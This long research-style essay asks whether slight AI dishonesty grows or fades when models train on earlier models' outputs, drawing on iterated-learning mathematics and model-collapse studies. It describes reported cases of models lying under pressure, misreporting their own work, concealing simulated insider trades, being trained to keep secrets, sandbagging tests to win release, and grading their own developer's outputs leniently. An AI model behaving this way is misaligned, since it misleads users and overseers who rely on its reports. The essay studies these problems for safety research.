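# Whether slight dishonesty grows or fades when AI models are trained on other models' outputs

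## The question and how a bias could pass from model to model

Large language models are AI systems that learn to write from very large amounts of text. Until a few years ago, people had written nearly all of it, but a growing part now comes from earlier models. Developers also use earlier models to grade new models' answers and select their training data. A fault in one model can therefore pass to the next, and this matters most for faults that are easy to overlook, such as a slight tendency to mislead.

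Suppose a model writes reports on experiments, and in 99 out of 100 its summary matches the results. In the other one, it describes a doubtful improvement as clear, although the figures it has just processed show otherwise. The developer trains a successor on a large batch of these reports, then uses the successor's reports to train a third model. Does the third model overstate its results in one report in a hundred, in two, or in almost none?

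A starting rate of that order is realistic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the developer's own account of its testing, states that the model's final report contradicted what it had actually done in about 0.18% of training episodes on tasks that earlier Claude models had also trained on. The true share is probably higher, because the detector flagged only clear-cut cases.

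A generation is one round of training on a predecessor's material, and a chain is a series of generations. The dishonesty rate is the share of a model's answers, on a fixed set of test questions, that mislead in this way. The gain is a model's dishonesty rate divided by its predecessor's. If the gain g stays constant, a starting rate r becomes r × gⁿ after n generations. Starting from 1%, a gain of 1.1 raises the rate to 1.1% after one generation and about 2.6% after ten. A gain of 0.9 lowers it to 0.9% after one generation and about 0.35% after ten, which is less than a seventh of the rate in the first chain.

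Differences that small are hard to measure. Distinguishing a rate of 1.1% from one of 1.0% by the usual statistical standards (5% significance, 80% power) requires roughly 160,000 answers from each model. A single-generation experiment of ordinary size could therefore miss a gain that matters a good deal over ten generations. The constant gain is also a simplification. A gain of 1.1 would push the rate past 100% before the fiftieth generation, so the gain has to change at some point.

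### What counts as a dishonest bias

A dishonest bias is a consistent tendency to say or imply things that contradict the model's own information, whether or not that information is correct. If a model gives the wrong year for a treaty because its training text had the wrong year, it has made a mistake. A model is being dishonest if it gives the right year when asked neutrally but a different year to a user who would prefer it.

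Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested this distinction in *The MASK Benchmark*. They asked a model a factual question three times in neutral terms, adding two indirect questions if the answer was yes or no, and took a consistent answer as the model's belief. Then they asked about the same matter in a situation that gave the model a reason to say something false, such as drafting a press statement. They counted an answer that contradicted the belief as a lie and a false belief as inaccuracy. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60).

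Under that pressure, ten well-known models of the time lied in 27% to 63% of cases. The gap between these figures and Anthropic's 0.18% shows how much a dishonesty rate depends on the questions, so a comparison across generations has to use the same questions.

Sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery that goes against the facts, overlaps with dishonesty but isn't the same thing. A model that calls a weak business plan excellent is sycophantic. It is also dishonest if it would list the plan's flaws when shown the plan with no sign of who wrote it. Planned deception also requires an attempt to create a false belief in order to achieve a goal. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a model that underperforms on a test because it reasons that a poor score makes its release more likely. The paper contrasts this with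 a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, which is probably acting on reflex. A dishonest bias doesn't require a plan, and the model that rounds up its results may do so only out of habit.

A misleading output also does not show, by itself, that the model prefers to mislead. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, illustrates this with a system that flips two coins. One coin decides whether it announces that it will trade on inside information, and the other decides whether it announces that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time the system trades and conceals it, though nothing in the system favours concealment. Language models' outputs also depend on chance, because the models usually pick each word at random from a weighted list. Shkolnikov gave two models a factual record and a yes-or-no question about it,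 and they sometimes gave the false answer even when they had ranked the true one higher. When the sampling rule allowed the false answer to be picked, about one sampled answer in five was false.

Changing what the listener knows gives better evidence of a preference. Shkolnikov placed two models in a simulated trading firm and told them either that their manager already knew about an inside tip or that she did not. With positively framed questions, the preference for concealing the tip was higher when the manager didn't know about it, by 59 percentage points in one model and 25 in the other. With negatively framed questions, the differences shrank to 8 points and 1 point. So the chance to mislead affected the answers, but how much depended heavily on the wording of the questions.

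Why a model wrote a false sentence matters less for training a successor than for judging the model itself, because the training text includes the sentence but not the reason for it. A successor trained to imitate a batch of reports moves towards the overstated ones whether they came from a preference or from chance. The cause probably still matters in one way, because falsehoods that cluster where they bring an advantage form a pattern that the successor can learn and extend to new cases.

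### Routes from one model to the next

The most direct route is through written examples. A developer has one model answer many prompts and trains the next model on the answers, usually by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning adjusts an existing model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the example answers become more probable. Some of the chains in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) started with only 24 examples. Commercial developers use this route too. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists, as training data, text and images generated by other models, including Anthropic models that are not on the market and that outsiders may never have tested.

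Self-distillation is a special case in which a model answers with extra material in its prompt, such as instructions, and then trains on its own answers with that material removed. Afterwards it gives the same kind of answer unprompted. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, used a variant of this to build models that hide something. They wrote instructions describing a secret, such as treating the user as a woman while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. The model followed these instructions while answering about 2,000 questions, plus ordinary trivia. A second model tidied the answers, and the researchers then deleted the instructions and fine-tuned on what was left. The resulting model kept the secret without the instructions. The same steps can make a model's successor give misleading answers by default, even if the original model gave them only because a prompt called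 for them.

Earlier models' outputs also reach later models through the web. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words, many of them from web pages. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that Anthropic names among its sources for Claude Opus 5. After correcting for AI detectors' errors, they estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited, and that this share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025. The share was 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked.

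The estimated share of pages does not measure the share of training data, because developers filter what they collect and the estimate includes pages that a model only polished. The AI text on the web also comes from many models and is mixed with human writing, which dilutes the quirks of any one model. But most of these pages don't record which model produced them, so a fault is hard to trace to its source.

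A bias can pass through scores and preferences even if the successor trains on none of the predecessor's own words. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked better, and makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse. Direct preference optimization, a common method, trains directly on these pairs. Other methods first train a scoring model on the comparisons and then reinforce answers that score well. Earlier models can write the candidate answers, rank them, or do both. If the ranking model slightly favours confident reports, the successor moves towards such reports, whoever wrote them.

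Anthropic has measured a bias of roughly this sort. It asked Claude Mythos 5.1 to grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, including misleading output, and told it in some cases that Claude had written them and in others that another company's model had. The grades were about 0.1 points out of 10 more lenient when it was told that Claude was the author. A difference that small would change which output was preferred only when the grades were nearly equal. Human ratings can have a similar effect, and Roe and colleagues single out sycophancy as a trait that users may reward.

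The last route is the choice of which data to keep. Suppose a developer generates more reports than it needs and a grader keeps the impressive ones. If an overstated report is three times as likely to be kept as an honest one, a 1% share among the reports written becomes about 2.9% among the reports kept. The gain is then close to 3 even if the successor copies its training data perfectly. Checking each report against the raw figures has the opposite effect. If the check removes half of the overstated reports, the share falls to about 0.5%. Selection can therefore outweigh any small distortion in the copying.

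### Fresh starts and continued weights

Chains differ in what passes along them besides data. In a fresh-start chain, every generation begins from the same original model. Write M₀ for that model and Dⱼ for the material that the previous generation produced; then

Mⱼ = train(M₀, Dⱼ).

Whatever the data fails to carry is lost, because the next model starts again from M₀ with the habits M₀ had. In a continued-weights chain each generation goes on training the one before:

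Mⱼ = train(Mⱼ₋₁, Dⱼ).

Here each round starts from weights that still contain the changes from earlier rounds, so small shifts in the same direction can add up.

Many of the experimental results depend on whether each new model starts from its predecessor's weights or from the original model. Roe and colleagues ran preference training both ways and found that traits grew reliably when the weights carried over, and mostly did not when each round restarted from the original model. Their explanation is that imitating a predecessor's outputs loses some of the trait with each copy, whereas their preference training rewarded each new model for being more like its predecessor and less like the original, a pressure with no natural stopping point.

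Commercial developers follow both patterns. A developer that keeps updating a released model on new user feedback comes close to a continued-weights chain. One that pretrains each new model from scratch is closer to a fresh start, but not identical to one, because the web data it trains on has changed since the previous model and now contains more text from earlier models.

### Why most experiments follow something other than lying

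Nobody appears to have tracked lying from a low starting rate through a long chain of models. Researchers have instead studied other traits as stand-ins. Roe and colleagues planted seven: a mystical and effusive tone, superstitious optimism, hopelessness, contempt for humanity, pessimism about the shares of the chipmaker NVIDIA, sycophancy, and general misalignment, such as giving reckless financial advice. Other experiments use harmless preferences.

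The main difficulty is that lying depends on belief, which is hard to establish. Cooney and colleagues argue that a model fine-tuned to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to conceal or deceive, and found limited evidence that these models held the contrary beliefs. Lie detectors do not yet solve this problem. Detectors that use a model's internal activity or its word probabilities scored between 0.81 and 0.85 when a prompt had told the model to lie, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. On models trained to lie, they scored between 0.50 and 0.65. A judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

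Dishonesty is harder to distinguish from error in a chain of models, each trained on the previous one's outputs. After several generations of training on the same false statement, a model may have no information left that contradicts it. It would then give the same false answer as earlier models, but by mistake. The rate of false statements would stay the same while the rate of dishonesty fell.

Sycophancy avoids most of these difficulties because, as Smith and colleagues observe, it can be measured from behaviour alone. A tone or a superstition is even easier to measure. Roe and colleagues had another model score each answer from 1 to 100. They used 12 questions per trait and counted a trait as growing only if its score rose by at least 15 points. This method suits strong traits but could not detect a rise from 1% to 1.1%. Other studies measure something closer to honesty. *Think Before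 You Lie* (2026) counts how often a model recommends deception, which is easy to score but is not the same as deceiving. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured dishonesty directly, but in models fine-tuned on bad examples rather than along a chain of models.

How well a stand-in trait predicts lying depends on what would limit lying. A false report conflicts with the figures it describes, and developers look for false reports. Harmless traits should survive copying somewhat better. For example, nothing in a model's other training data contradicts a fondness for lucky numbers, and few developers would bother to filter it out. This argument is weaker where the people or models doing the grading reward overstated results, and there sycophancy is probably the better stand-in.

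## What mathematical models of repeated learning predict

Researchers who study how languages change worked on a similar problem long before AI models trained on each other's output. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, defines iterated learning as learning a behaviour by observing someone who learned it in the same way. Children learn language this way, and each learner can change it slightly.

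Mathematical models of repeated learning describe a chain of learners. The first learner sees some data, infers a rule that could have produced them, and uses that rule to produce new data. The second learner sees only the new data, infers its own rule, and produces data for the third. A chain of AI models fits this description if the data are training examples and the rule is a way of answering, such as reporting results accurately or rounding doubtful ones up.

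The learners' prior largely determines where such a chain ends up. A prior is what a learner is inclined to do or believe before it sees the data. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, suggest thinking of it as the amount of evidence a learner needs before it adopts a rule. The prior covers everything that makes a rule easy or hard to learn, including earlier training and memory limits, so a language model can have a prior in this sense whether or not it has beliefs.

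### Learners who sample return to their prior

Griffiths and Kalish assumed that each learner follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Let P(h) be the prior probability of rule h, and P(d | h) the probability that rule h produces data d. After seeing d, the learner gives h the probability

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d),

where P(d) is the probability of the data averaged over all the rules, each weighted by its prior. This updated probability is the posterior. In the simplest version the learner then samples, which means that it adopts a rule at random in proportion to the posteriors. It adopts a rule with a posterior of 70% seven times in ten. Then it produces new data with that rule for the next learner, who has the same prior.

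Each learner sees only its predecessor's data, so its chance of adopting rule i depends only on the rule j that the predecessor used. Adding up over all the data sets the predecessor could have produced gives

q(i | j) = Σ P(i | d) × P(d | j).

Suppose one learner in the chain holds each rule i with its prior probability, P(i). The data d it produces then have probability P(d), and the next learner adopts rule i with probability Σ P(i | d) × P(d), summed over all possible data. By Bayes' rule, each term equals P(d | i) × P(i). The probabilities P(d | i) add up to 1, so the sum equals P(i). The next learner, and every one after it, therefore also holds each rule with its prior probability.

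A general theorem about such chains shows that the probabilities approach the same stable distribution from any starting point, provided that learners can eventually get from any rule to any other and do not cycle between rules at fixed intervals. The prior affects the chain in every generation, while the seed (the trait given to the first model) affects it only once.

The prior influences learners only when the data leave some doubt about which rule produced them. If two rules never give the same answer and learners never make mistakes, each learner can identify its predecessor's rule with certainty, and the initial rule lasts forever. Convergence also applies to the probability of each rule, not to any one learner. If the prior gives a dishonest rule a probability of 10%, one learner in ten follows that rule late in the chain.

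### How a dishonesty rate would change

Slight dishonesty is a matter of degree, so a model of rates suits it better than a model of choosing between whole rules. Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, modelled learners who estimate how often a speaker uses each of two words for the same object. The same mathematics applies to how often a model answers dishonestly. The learner's prior is a beta distribution, which can take many shapes over the rates from 0 to 1. It has the same effect as having already seen s examples, of which a share μ were dishonest. (Reali and Griffiths used the symmetrical case, in which μ is one half.) If the learner then sees k dishonest answers among n, its posterior mean is (k + sμ)/(n + s).

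Averaged over many chains, k/n equals the predecessor's dishonesty rate. The expected rate m(t) in generation t therefore follows

m(t + 1) = λ m(t) + (1 − λ) μ, with λ = n/(n + s).

With 400 examples and a prior strength s of 100, λ is 0.8, so the distance between the current rate and the prior mean μ shrinks to 80% of its previous value each generation. The table shows two such chains.

| Generation | Seed 5%, prior mean 1% | Seed 1%, prior mean 20% |
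|---|---|---|
| 0 (seed) | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 2.3% | 13.8% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 18.0% |

Dishonesty falls in the chain with the more dishonest seed and rises towards 20% in the chain with the nearly honest seed. The learner's inclination determines the level at which each chain ends, whatever the seed.

The gain isn't constant here. Dividing the formula by m(t) gives a gain of λ + (1 − λ)μ/m(t), which is above 1 whenever the current rate is below the prior mean. In the rising chain, the gain falls from 4.8 in the first generation to about 1.03 in the tenth. An experimenter who assumed that the first gain would repeat every generation would greatly overestimate the growth, while measuring only the tenth generation would show almost none.

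The chain approaches the 20% prior mean more slowly when each generation trains on more examples. With 400 examples, it closes half the gap in about three generations. With 10,000 examples and the same prior, that takes about 70 generations, and a starting rate of 1% would reach only 2.8% after ten. A developer with large training sets and few generations might never get near the prior mean.

These are averages, and individual chains vary around them. If learners sample and the prior has a mean of 1% and a strength of 100, about one in twenty learners late in the chain would have a dishonesty rate above 3%.

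Reali and Griffiths also ran chains of people, in which each participant learned words for objects from the previous participant's answers. The first generation's answers did not reveal a preference for using one word consistently, but after a few generations that preference was very clear. Experiments on AI models that stop after one round could miss a weak inclination in the same way.

### Learners who pick the likeliest rule

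A learner can also choose the rule with the highest posterior probability every time. This can make the outcome quite different, as a case with two rules shows.

Suppose learners have a prior of 60% for an honest rule and 40% for a flattering one, and the two rules disagree on every question. Each learner sees one answer from its predecessor. One answer in ten is a slip, where the predecessor gives the other rule's answer.

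A learner who sees an honest answer raises the probability of the honest rule from 60% to 93%, and one who sees a flattering answer lowers it to 14%. If learners sample a rule from these probabilities, the successor of an honest learner is honest 85% of the time, and the successor of a flattering learner is honest 22% of the time. The chain settles at 60% honest and 40% flattering, where moves in both directions balance, as the theorem requires. Five generations after a flattering seed, a learner already has a 54% chance of being honest.

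A learner who picks the likeliest rule treats a 93% chance that the rule is honest as a yes and a 14% chance as a no. It therefore adopts whichever rule fits the one answer it saw, and gets its predecessor's rule wrong one time in ten, equally often in each direction. The chain settles at 50/50 between the two rules, and the prior in favour of honesty has no effect.

If 45% of answers are slips instead, a flattering answer is such weak evidence that the honest rule keeps a posterior of 55%. Every learner, starting with the first, therefore picks the honest rule whatever it sees. Samplers would still settle at 60/40. Picking can thus erase a prior or exaggerate it, depending on how informative the data are. Here it switches from erasing to exaggerating when the error rate passes 40%, the prior probability of the less favoured rule.

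Dishonest and honest models usually agree on most questions, which changes the result again. Suppose the two rules give the same answer to half of all questions, and the slip rate is again 10%. When the learner sees an answer that fits both rules, it picks the honest rule because its prior favors honesty. A flattering learner's successor then has a 55% chance of being honest, while an honest learner's successor has only a 5% chance of being flattering. In the long run, about 92% of the learners in the chain are honest. A prior of 51% or 85% would give the same result, because the prior only decides cases where the answer fits both rules.

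Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths found in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language* that transmission can accentuate a very small bias towards regular forms, such as a past tense that follows one pattern. By Kirby's account, languages in the model from their later paper (Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths, 2007) became far more regular than the learners' prior favoured. This depended on the learners having a bias, but not on how strong it was. Learners who saw fewer examples amplified the bias more.

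Picking the most likely value also matters when the learner estimates a rate. A prior with a mean of 1% and a strength of 100 peaks at zero, because most of its weight lies on very low rates and a thin tail of higher rates raises the mean. Learners who adopt the most likely rate move towards that peak, so their expected rate falls from a 5% seed to about 1.7% after five generations and continues towards zero instead of levelling off at 1%.

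*Model 16*, an online tutorial with simulations of this theory, describes mixed evidence on which kind of learner people resemble. Reali and Griffiths' participants behaved more like samplers, while other work found that picking is the more stable strategy under evolution. It is also hard to say which kind language models resemble. Their random choice of words looks like sampling, but a fine-tuned model has a single set of weights, which looks more like picking one estimate.

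### A theorem about language models

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, apply the theory to language models. (This is not the group behind the MASK benchmark.) They divide each generation into three phases. In the imitation phase, a new learner starts from the original prior and updates on its predecessor's examples. In the interaction phase, it carries out a task, and feedback eliminates the rules that fail. In the transmission phase, it picks the most likely remaining rule and writes examples for its successor.

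Their theorem states that after enough generations the learners put all their weight on a single rule, and that this rule is a peak of the prior among the rules that survive the interaction phase. The proof treats each learner as choosing the rule h that maximises

(1/n) log P₀(h) + the average of log p(d | h) over the n examples,

where P₀ is the shared prior. If the examples represent the predecessor's rule accurately, no rule fits them better than that rule itself. A learner therefore changes to another rule only if the other rule has a higher prior. The prior probability of the chosen rule can rise from one generation to the next but never fall, so the chain climbs until it can climb no further.

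The theorem doesn't guarantee that the chain reaches the highest peak. The learner changes rules only if the gain in prior outweighs the loss of fit, and the factor 1/n reduces the prior's weight as the number of examples grows. In the two-rule case with 10% slips, the loss of fit is always too large, so a flattering seed would stay flattering even though the honest rule has the higher prior. Real samples vary by chance, so the chain can occasionally change rules. With 11 examples per generation, a learner would mistake its predecessor's rule about 3 times in 10,000, and a flattering seed would last for more than 3,000 generations on average. Ren and colleagues note that too many examples slow the process down, but they also call the amplification "inevitable", which is too strong for cases like this one.

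A second result connects the theorem to language models through in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt with no change to its weights. Ren and colleagues build on earlier work that treats this ability as approximate Bayesian updating. They argue that a model behaves as if it first picked the most likely rule behind the examples and then answered by that rule. Their argument requires many examples, so that the posterior probability of every other rule shrinks toward zero. But many examples also leave the prior with little influence, so the conditions that make a language model resemble a picker also make it mostly copy its predecessor.

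The experiments show that amplification happens when there are few examples. In one task, a model received groups of objects and whether each group switched on a light. It then stated a rule that marked each of five objects as on, off or undetermined, which allows 243 possible rules, and wrote new examples for the next generation. The researchers ran the task on early models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku. In the test that tracked every rule's probability, almost all the probability was on one rule within about six generations.

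They then introduced a bias by renaming one object "screen" and adding a sentence to the prompt about turning off the screen after the experiment. Although that sentence had nothing to do with the light, the models became more likely over the generations to conclude that the screen was an "off" object. This happened faster when the hint was stronger. When the evidence for the true rule was weak, the conclusion became nearly certain at five of the six hint strengths they tried.

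The tests of the interaction phase are the most relevant to dishonesty. The researchers gave a model eight starting examples and had an external program check each proposed rule against them. Without the check, the final rules of a 2024 version of GPT-3.5 explained 5.6 of the eight examples on average, and 80% of those rules had the screen as "off". With the check, the rules explained 7.4 examples, but all of them had the screen as "off". The biased rule fitted the examples as well as the alternative, so the check could not remove it. A check on whether reports match the figures would likewise miss a bias that shows up only in emphasis or omissions.

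A simulation with idealised learners shows more clearly how a well-chosen check helps. The learners named four objects, and the easiest language to learn used one word for all of them. Without interaction, this language took over, even though it was useless for telling the objects apart. When the learners also had to identify objects from each other's words, a language with a systematic word for each object took over, whichever language they started with.

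In another experiment, models saw 20 example acronyms, invented 20 new ones, and passed those on. Language models tend to produce common words, so the researchers counted how many of the acronyms were common words. When two of the starting 20 were common, 44% were common by the end. When four to ten were common, the final share was between 92% and 98%. The models' habits outweighed most of the starting mixtures, much as a high prior mean outweighs a low seed. A filter that passed on only uncommon acronyms kept the final share between 22% and 50%.

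In the last experiment, Ren and colleagues changed the model's weights by training Llama 2, an openly available model, with repeated rounds of direct preference optimization. In each round, the model wrote several answers and another model ranked them for helpfulness. The answers grew longer and longer. Telling the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed this growth without much loss of helpfulness, but a stronger demand for brevity made the answers worse.

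This supports the theorem less strongly than the prompt experiments do. Each round continued from the previous round's weights, whereas the theorem assumes that every learner starts from the original prior. The ranking model may also have scored long answers higher, in which case the growth came from selection rather than the learner's bias.

### What a language model's prior on honesty could be

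In a fresh-start chain, the obvious estimate of the prior mean is the original model's dishonesty rate, which an experimenter can measure before giving the model any seed data. If 1% of the model's answers and 5% of those in the seed data are misleading, the theory predicts that dishonesty will decay. If the two rates are reversed, it predicts that dishonesty will grow.

One round of training is enough to estimate the strength of the prior. Suppose a model's rate of misleading outputs rises from 1% to 4.2% after training on 400 examples, 5% of which are misleading. The rate has moved 80% of the way to the rate in the data, so λ is 0.8 and s is 100. In principle this one measurement gives a forecast for the whole chain, though the forecast's accuracy is limited by how accurately the rates were measured.

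A model's prior on honesty will differ between situations, as the wide gap between the rates in the MASK tests and in Anthropic's training episodes suggests. A prior mean of 20% dishonesty is quite possible for requests that give the model a reason to mislead, even if the mean for routine summaries is close to zero. A starting rate of 1% could therefore fade in the summaries and grow in answers to those requests. A test set that mixed the two could show a steady overall rate while the rate for each was changing.

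A bias towards simplicity could also favour some kinds of dishonesty over others. In the simulation with four objects, Ren and colleagues gave simpler languages a higher prior because people find them easier to learn. If language models also favour simple rules, "report what the figures show" should have an advantage over "report what the figures show, except when a result is slightly disappointing". But the theory gives no reason to expect a simple honest rule to have an advantage over a simple dishonest one, such as "call every result a success".

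Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used iterated learning to measure GPT-4's priors. In one task, they told it the age of a randomly chosen man and asked how long he would live. Then they drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan and asked again. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task. The answers stopped depending on the starting point after two steps for lifespans and after 11 for films' box-office takings. In the tasks with known human priors, GPT-4's priors broadly resembled people's. None of the tasks concerned honesty. A version for honesty could show a model a set of reports, some of them overstated, have it write more, and use those as the next examples. The results would depend on the assumption that in-context learning is roughly Bayesian, and they would describe how the model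 behaves when prompted, not necessarily how it behaves after fine-tuning.

### Whether fine-tuning is close enough to Bayesian learning

The Bayesian account can apply to a model that doesn't calculate posteriors. Griffiths and Kalish present it as a description of the problem a learner solves, and it holds as long as the learner's method comes close to the solution. They note that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used to train neural networks, can amount to picking the most likely rule. Ren and colleagues add that the various training methods all make the predecessor's examples more probable, as Bayesian updating does.

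That shared direction connects the Bayesian model to fine-tuning only loosely, because Bayes' rule fixes how much weight the data get against the prior, while a developer who fine-tunes a model sets this balance through the step size and the number of passes over the data. If several passes make 400 examples count like 4,000, λ rises from 0.8 to about 0.98, and closing half the gap to the prior takes 28 generations instead of 3. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning usually doesn't follow the Bayesian assumption strictly, because developers tend to stop before the model has fully learned the data.

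The models' prediction about direction is more reliable than their prediction about speed. A fresh-start model that ends up anywhere between its original behaviour and its training data will move the chain towards the original behaviour, whatever the size of the step. The theory would therefore predict the finding by Roe and colleagues that planted traits mostly fail to grow in fresh-start chains, if the original model showed little of those traits. The argument fails if training carries the model past its data, for example if a few overstated reports make it overstate more often than the reports did.

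In a continued-weights chain, each learner's prior is its predecessor's final state, so m(t) replaces μ in the formula. This gives m(t + 1) = m(t), which means the rate stays the same on average, whatever the value of λ. A Bayesian learner that trains on its own typical output learns nothing new about how often to mislead. If dishonesty grows in such a chain, the cause must lie outside this model, in selection or in a training objective that rewards more than imitation.

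Commercial chains also mix learners with different priors, since developers change their methods and train on text from each other's models. *Model 16* simulates a chain in which half the learners have a weak prior for high rates, with a mean of 67%, and half have a strong prior for low rates, with a mean of 9%. Each learner sees ten examples. The formula for the expected rate puts the chain's long-run mean at about 27%, below the 38% average of the two priors, because learners with the stronger prior move further from the data they receive. In another simulation, 5% of the learners had an extreme prior and the rest had none, and the 5% moved the whole chain towards that prior. One generation with a strong inclination towards or against honesty could therefore affect the chain more than several generations that mostly copy.

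## Model collapse and the fate of rare behaviour

A learner's prior can pull a chain of models towards honesty or away from it. Chance matters too, especially for a behaviour as rare as one misleading report in a hundred. Model collapse is the loss of variety, and later of quality, when models train repeatedly on model outputs. Rare behaviour is lost first, which could include slight dishonesty but also the rarer kinds of honesty.

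### How chance removes a rare behaviour

Suppose a model misleads in 1% of its answers, and a developer picks 100 answers at random to train the successor. The chance that none of them is misleading is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 10,000 answers, the chance is practically zero. A behaviour with rate r is missing from n random examples with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−rn). At the 0.18% rate that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos 5.1, a random set of 400 examples would contain no instance of the behaviour about half the time.

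Suppose that each model misleads at exactly the rate in its training examples, with no prior and no selection. If k of the n examples are misleading, the next model misleads at a rate of k/n. The number of misleading examples it writes for its successor then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The expected rate is the same in every generation, so the average gain is exactly 1.

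In a single chain, the rate drifts up and down by chance. Every chain eventually reaches 0 or 100% and stays there, because the data no longer contain any example of the alternative. Since the average over many chains remains 1%, a behaviour that starts at 1% must vanish in 99% of chains and take over completely in the other 1%. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, prove the general version for a simple language model, where the probability that a possible next word ends up as the only one equals its starting share.

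This can take a very long time. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, show that the chance of a rare item surviving k generations is roughly

1 − e^(−c·gₖ), with g₁ = 1 and gₖ₊₁ = 1 − e^(−gₖ),

where c is the number of times the item appeared in the original data. For a 1% behaviour this gives the following chances of loss.

| Examples per generation | Lost after 1 generation | Lost after 10 | Lost after 100 |
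|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 14% |

In the top row, 16% of chains still show the behaviour after ten generations. The average rate across all chains is still 1%, so the chains that show the behaviour average about 6%. A researcher who reported only those chains would find sixfold growth that came from chance alone.

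Chance can matter even in commercial training sets, which are much larger than 10,000 examples, because its effect depends on how many examples cover a given situation. Seddik and colleagues point out that a language model learns separate probabilities for each context, and there are so many contexts that each has few examples. A batch of 50,000 reports might include only 100 on failed experiments, and the successor would learn how to report failure mainly from those 100.

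### Why real models lose rare text faster

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, made the problem widely known. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare content, from late collapse, in which its output barely resembles the original data. They attribute collapse to finite samples, models that cannot represent the data exactly, and training methods that introduce their own errors.

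"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" describes an experiment in which OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, was fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote continuations of passages from those articles, the next generation trained on the continuations, and the process was repeated. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, was 34 after training on the real articles. Training on generated text alone raised it by 20 to 28 points, but the damage was minor when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth generation trained without real data produced a list of jackrabbits in different colours.

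Later generations produced more of the text to which the original model assigned a high probability, but also some text that it would never have produced. Collapse therefore adds errors as well as removing rare behaviour. A chain of models could lose a misleading habit and still make more false statements, though these would be mistakes rather than dishonesty.

The way a model generates text can remove rare behaviour much faster than chance does. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuations. Top-p sampling, another common method, limits the choice to the most likely next words whose probabilities add up to a set threshold, often 95%. Suppose a single word decides whether a report is accurate, and the accurate word has a probability of 99%. With a 95% threshold, the model never picks the other word, so the misleading version disappears in one generation,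 however many reports the model writes. Lowering the temperature, which makes likely words even more likely, has a milder effect. At a temperature of 0.8, a 1% option falls to about 0.3%.

A slight bias can persist despite this if it is concentrated in a few situations. A model that misleads half the time in one situation out of fifty also has an overall rate of 1%, but neither setting would reduce it, because in that situation the misleading word is as likely as the accurate one. Falsehoods concentrated where they bring an advantage should therefore survive copying better than falsehoods spread thinly over all answers.

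The same process can remove correct and useful text. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025), a position paper on language diversity, describes earlier machine translation experiments in which systems favoured the masculine *président* over *présidente* as the French for "president". The feminine plural *présidentes* disappeared entirely.

### Keeping real data in the mix

Shumailov and colleagues' main experiment replaced the old data in every generation, which few developers would do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared this with adding each generation's output to all the earlier data. They trained small language models from scratch on simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data came from models. The models' predictions got worse with each generation when new data replaced old, but stayed as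 good or improved when the data accumulated.

When models purely copy the accumulated data, the second batch makes up half of the total, the third a third, and so on, so each new batch moves the overall rate less than the one before. The variance of the overall rate grows in proportion to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. With 100 examples per batch, a 1% behaviour would typically stay within about 1.3 percentage points of its original rate, however many batches were added. If the original data contain the behaviour, it can become rarer in the accumulated data but cannot disappear.

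But a model can lose details even when its average error is low. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image models on photographs of faces. With accumulated data, the generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but they no longer seemed to include glasses or accessories.

*Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) found a similar problem within a single category. The researchers trained image models on a mix of real and generated pictures of clothing, after distorting some of the generated ones. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Counting reports with a "limitations" section could mislead in the same way, because the count could stay level even if the sections no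 longer mentioned anything that had gone wrong.

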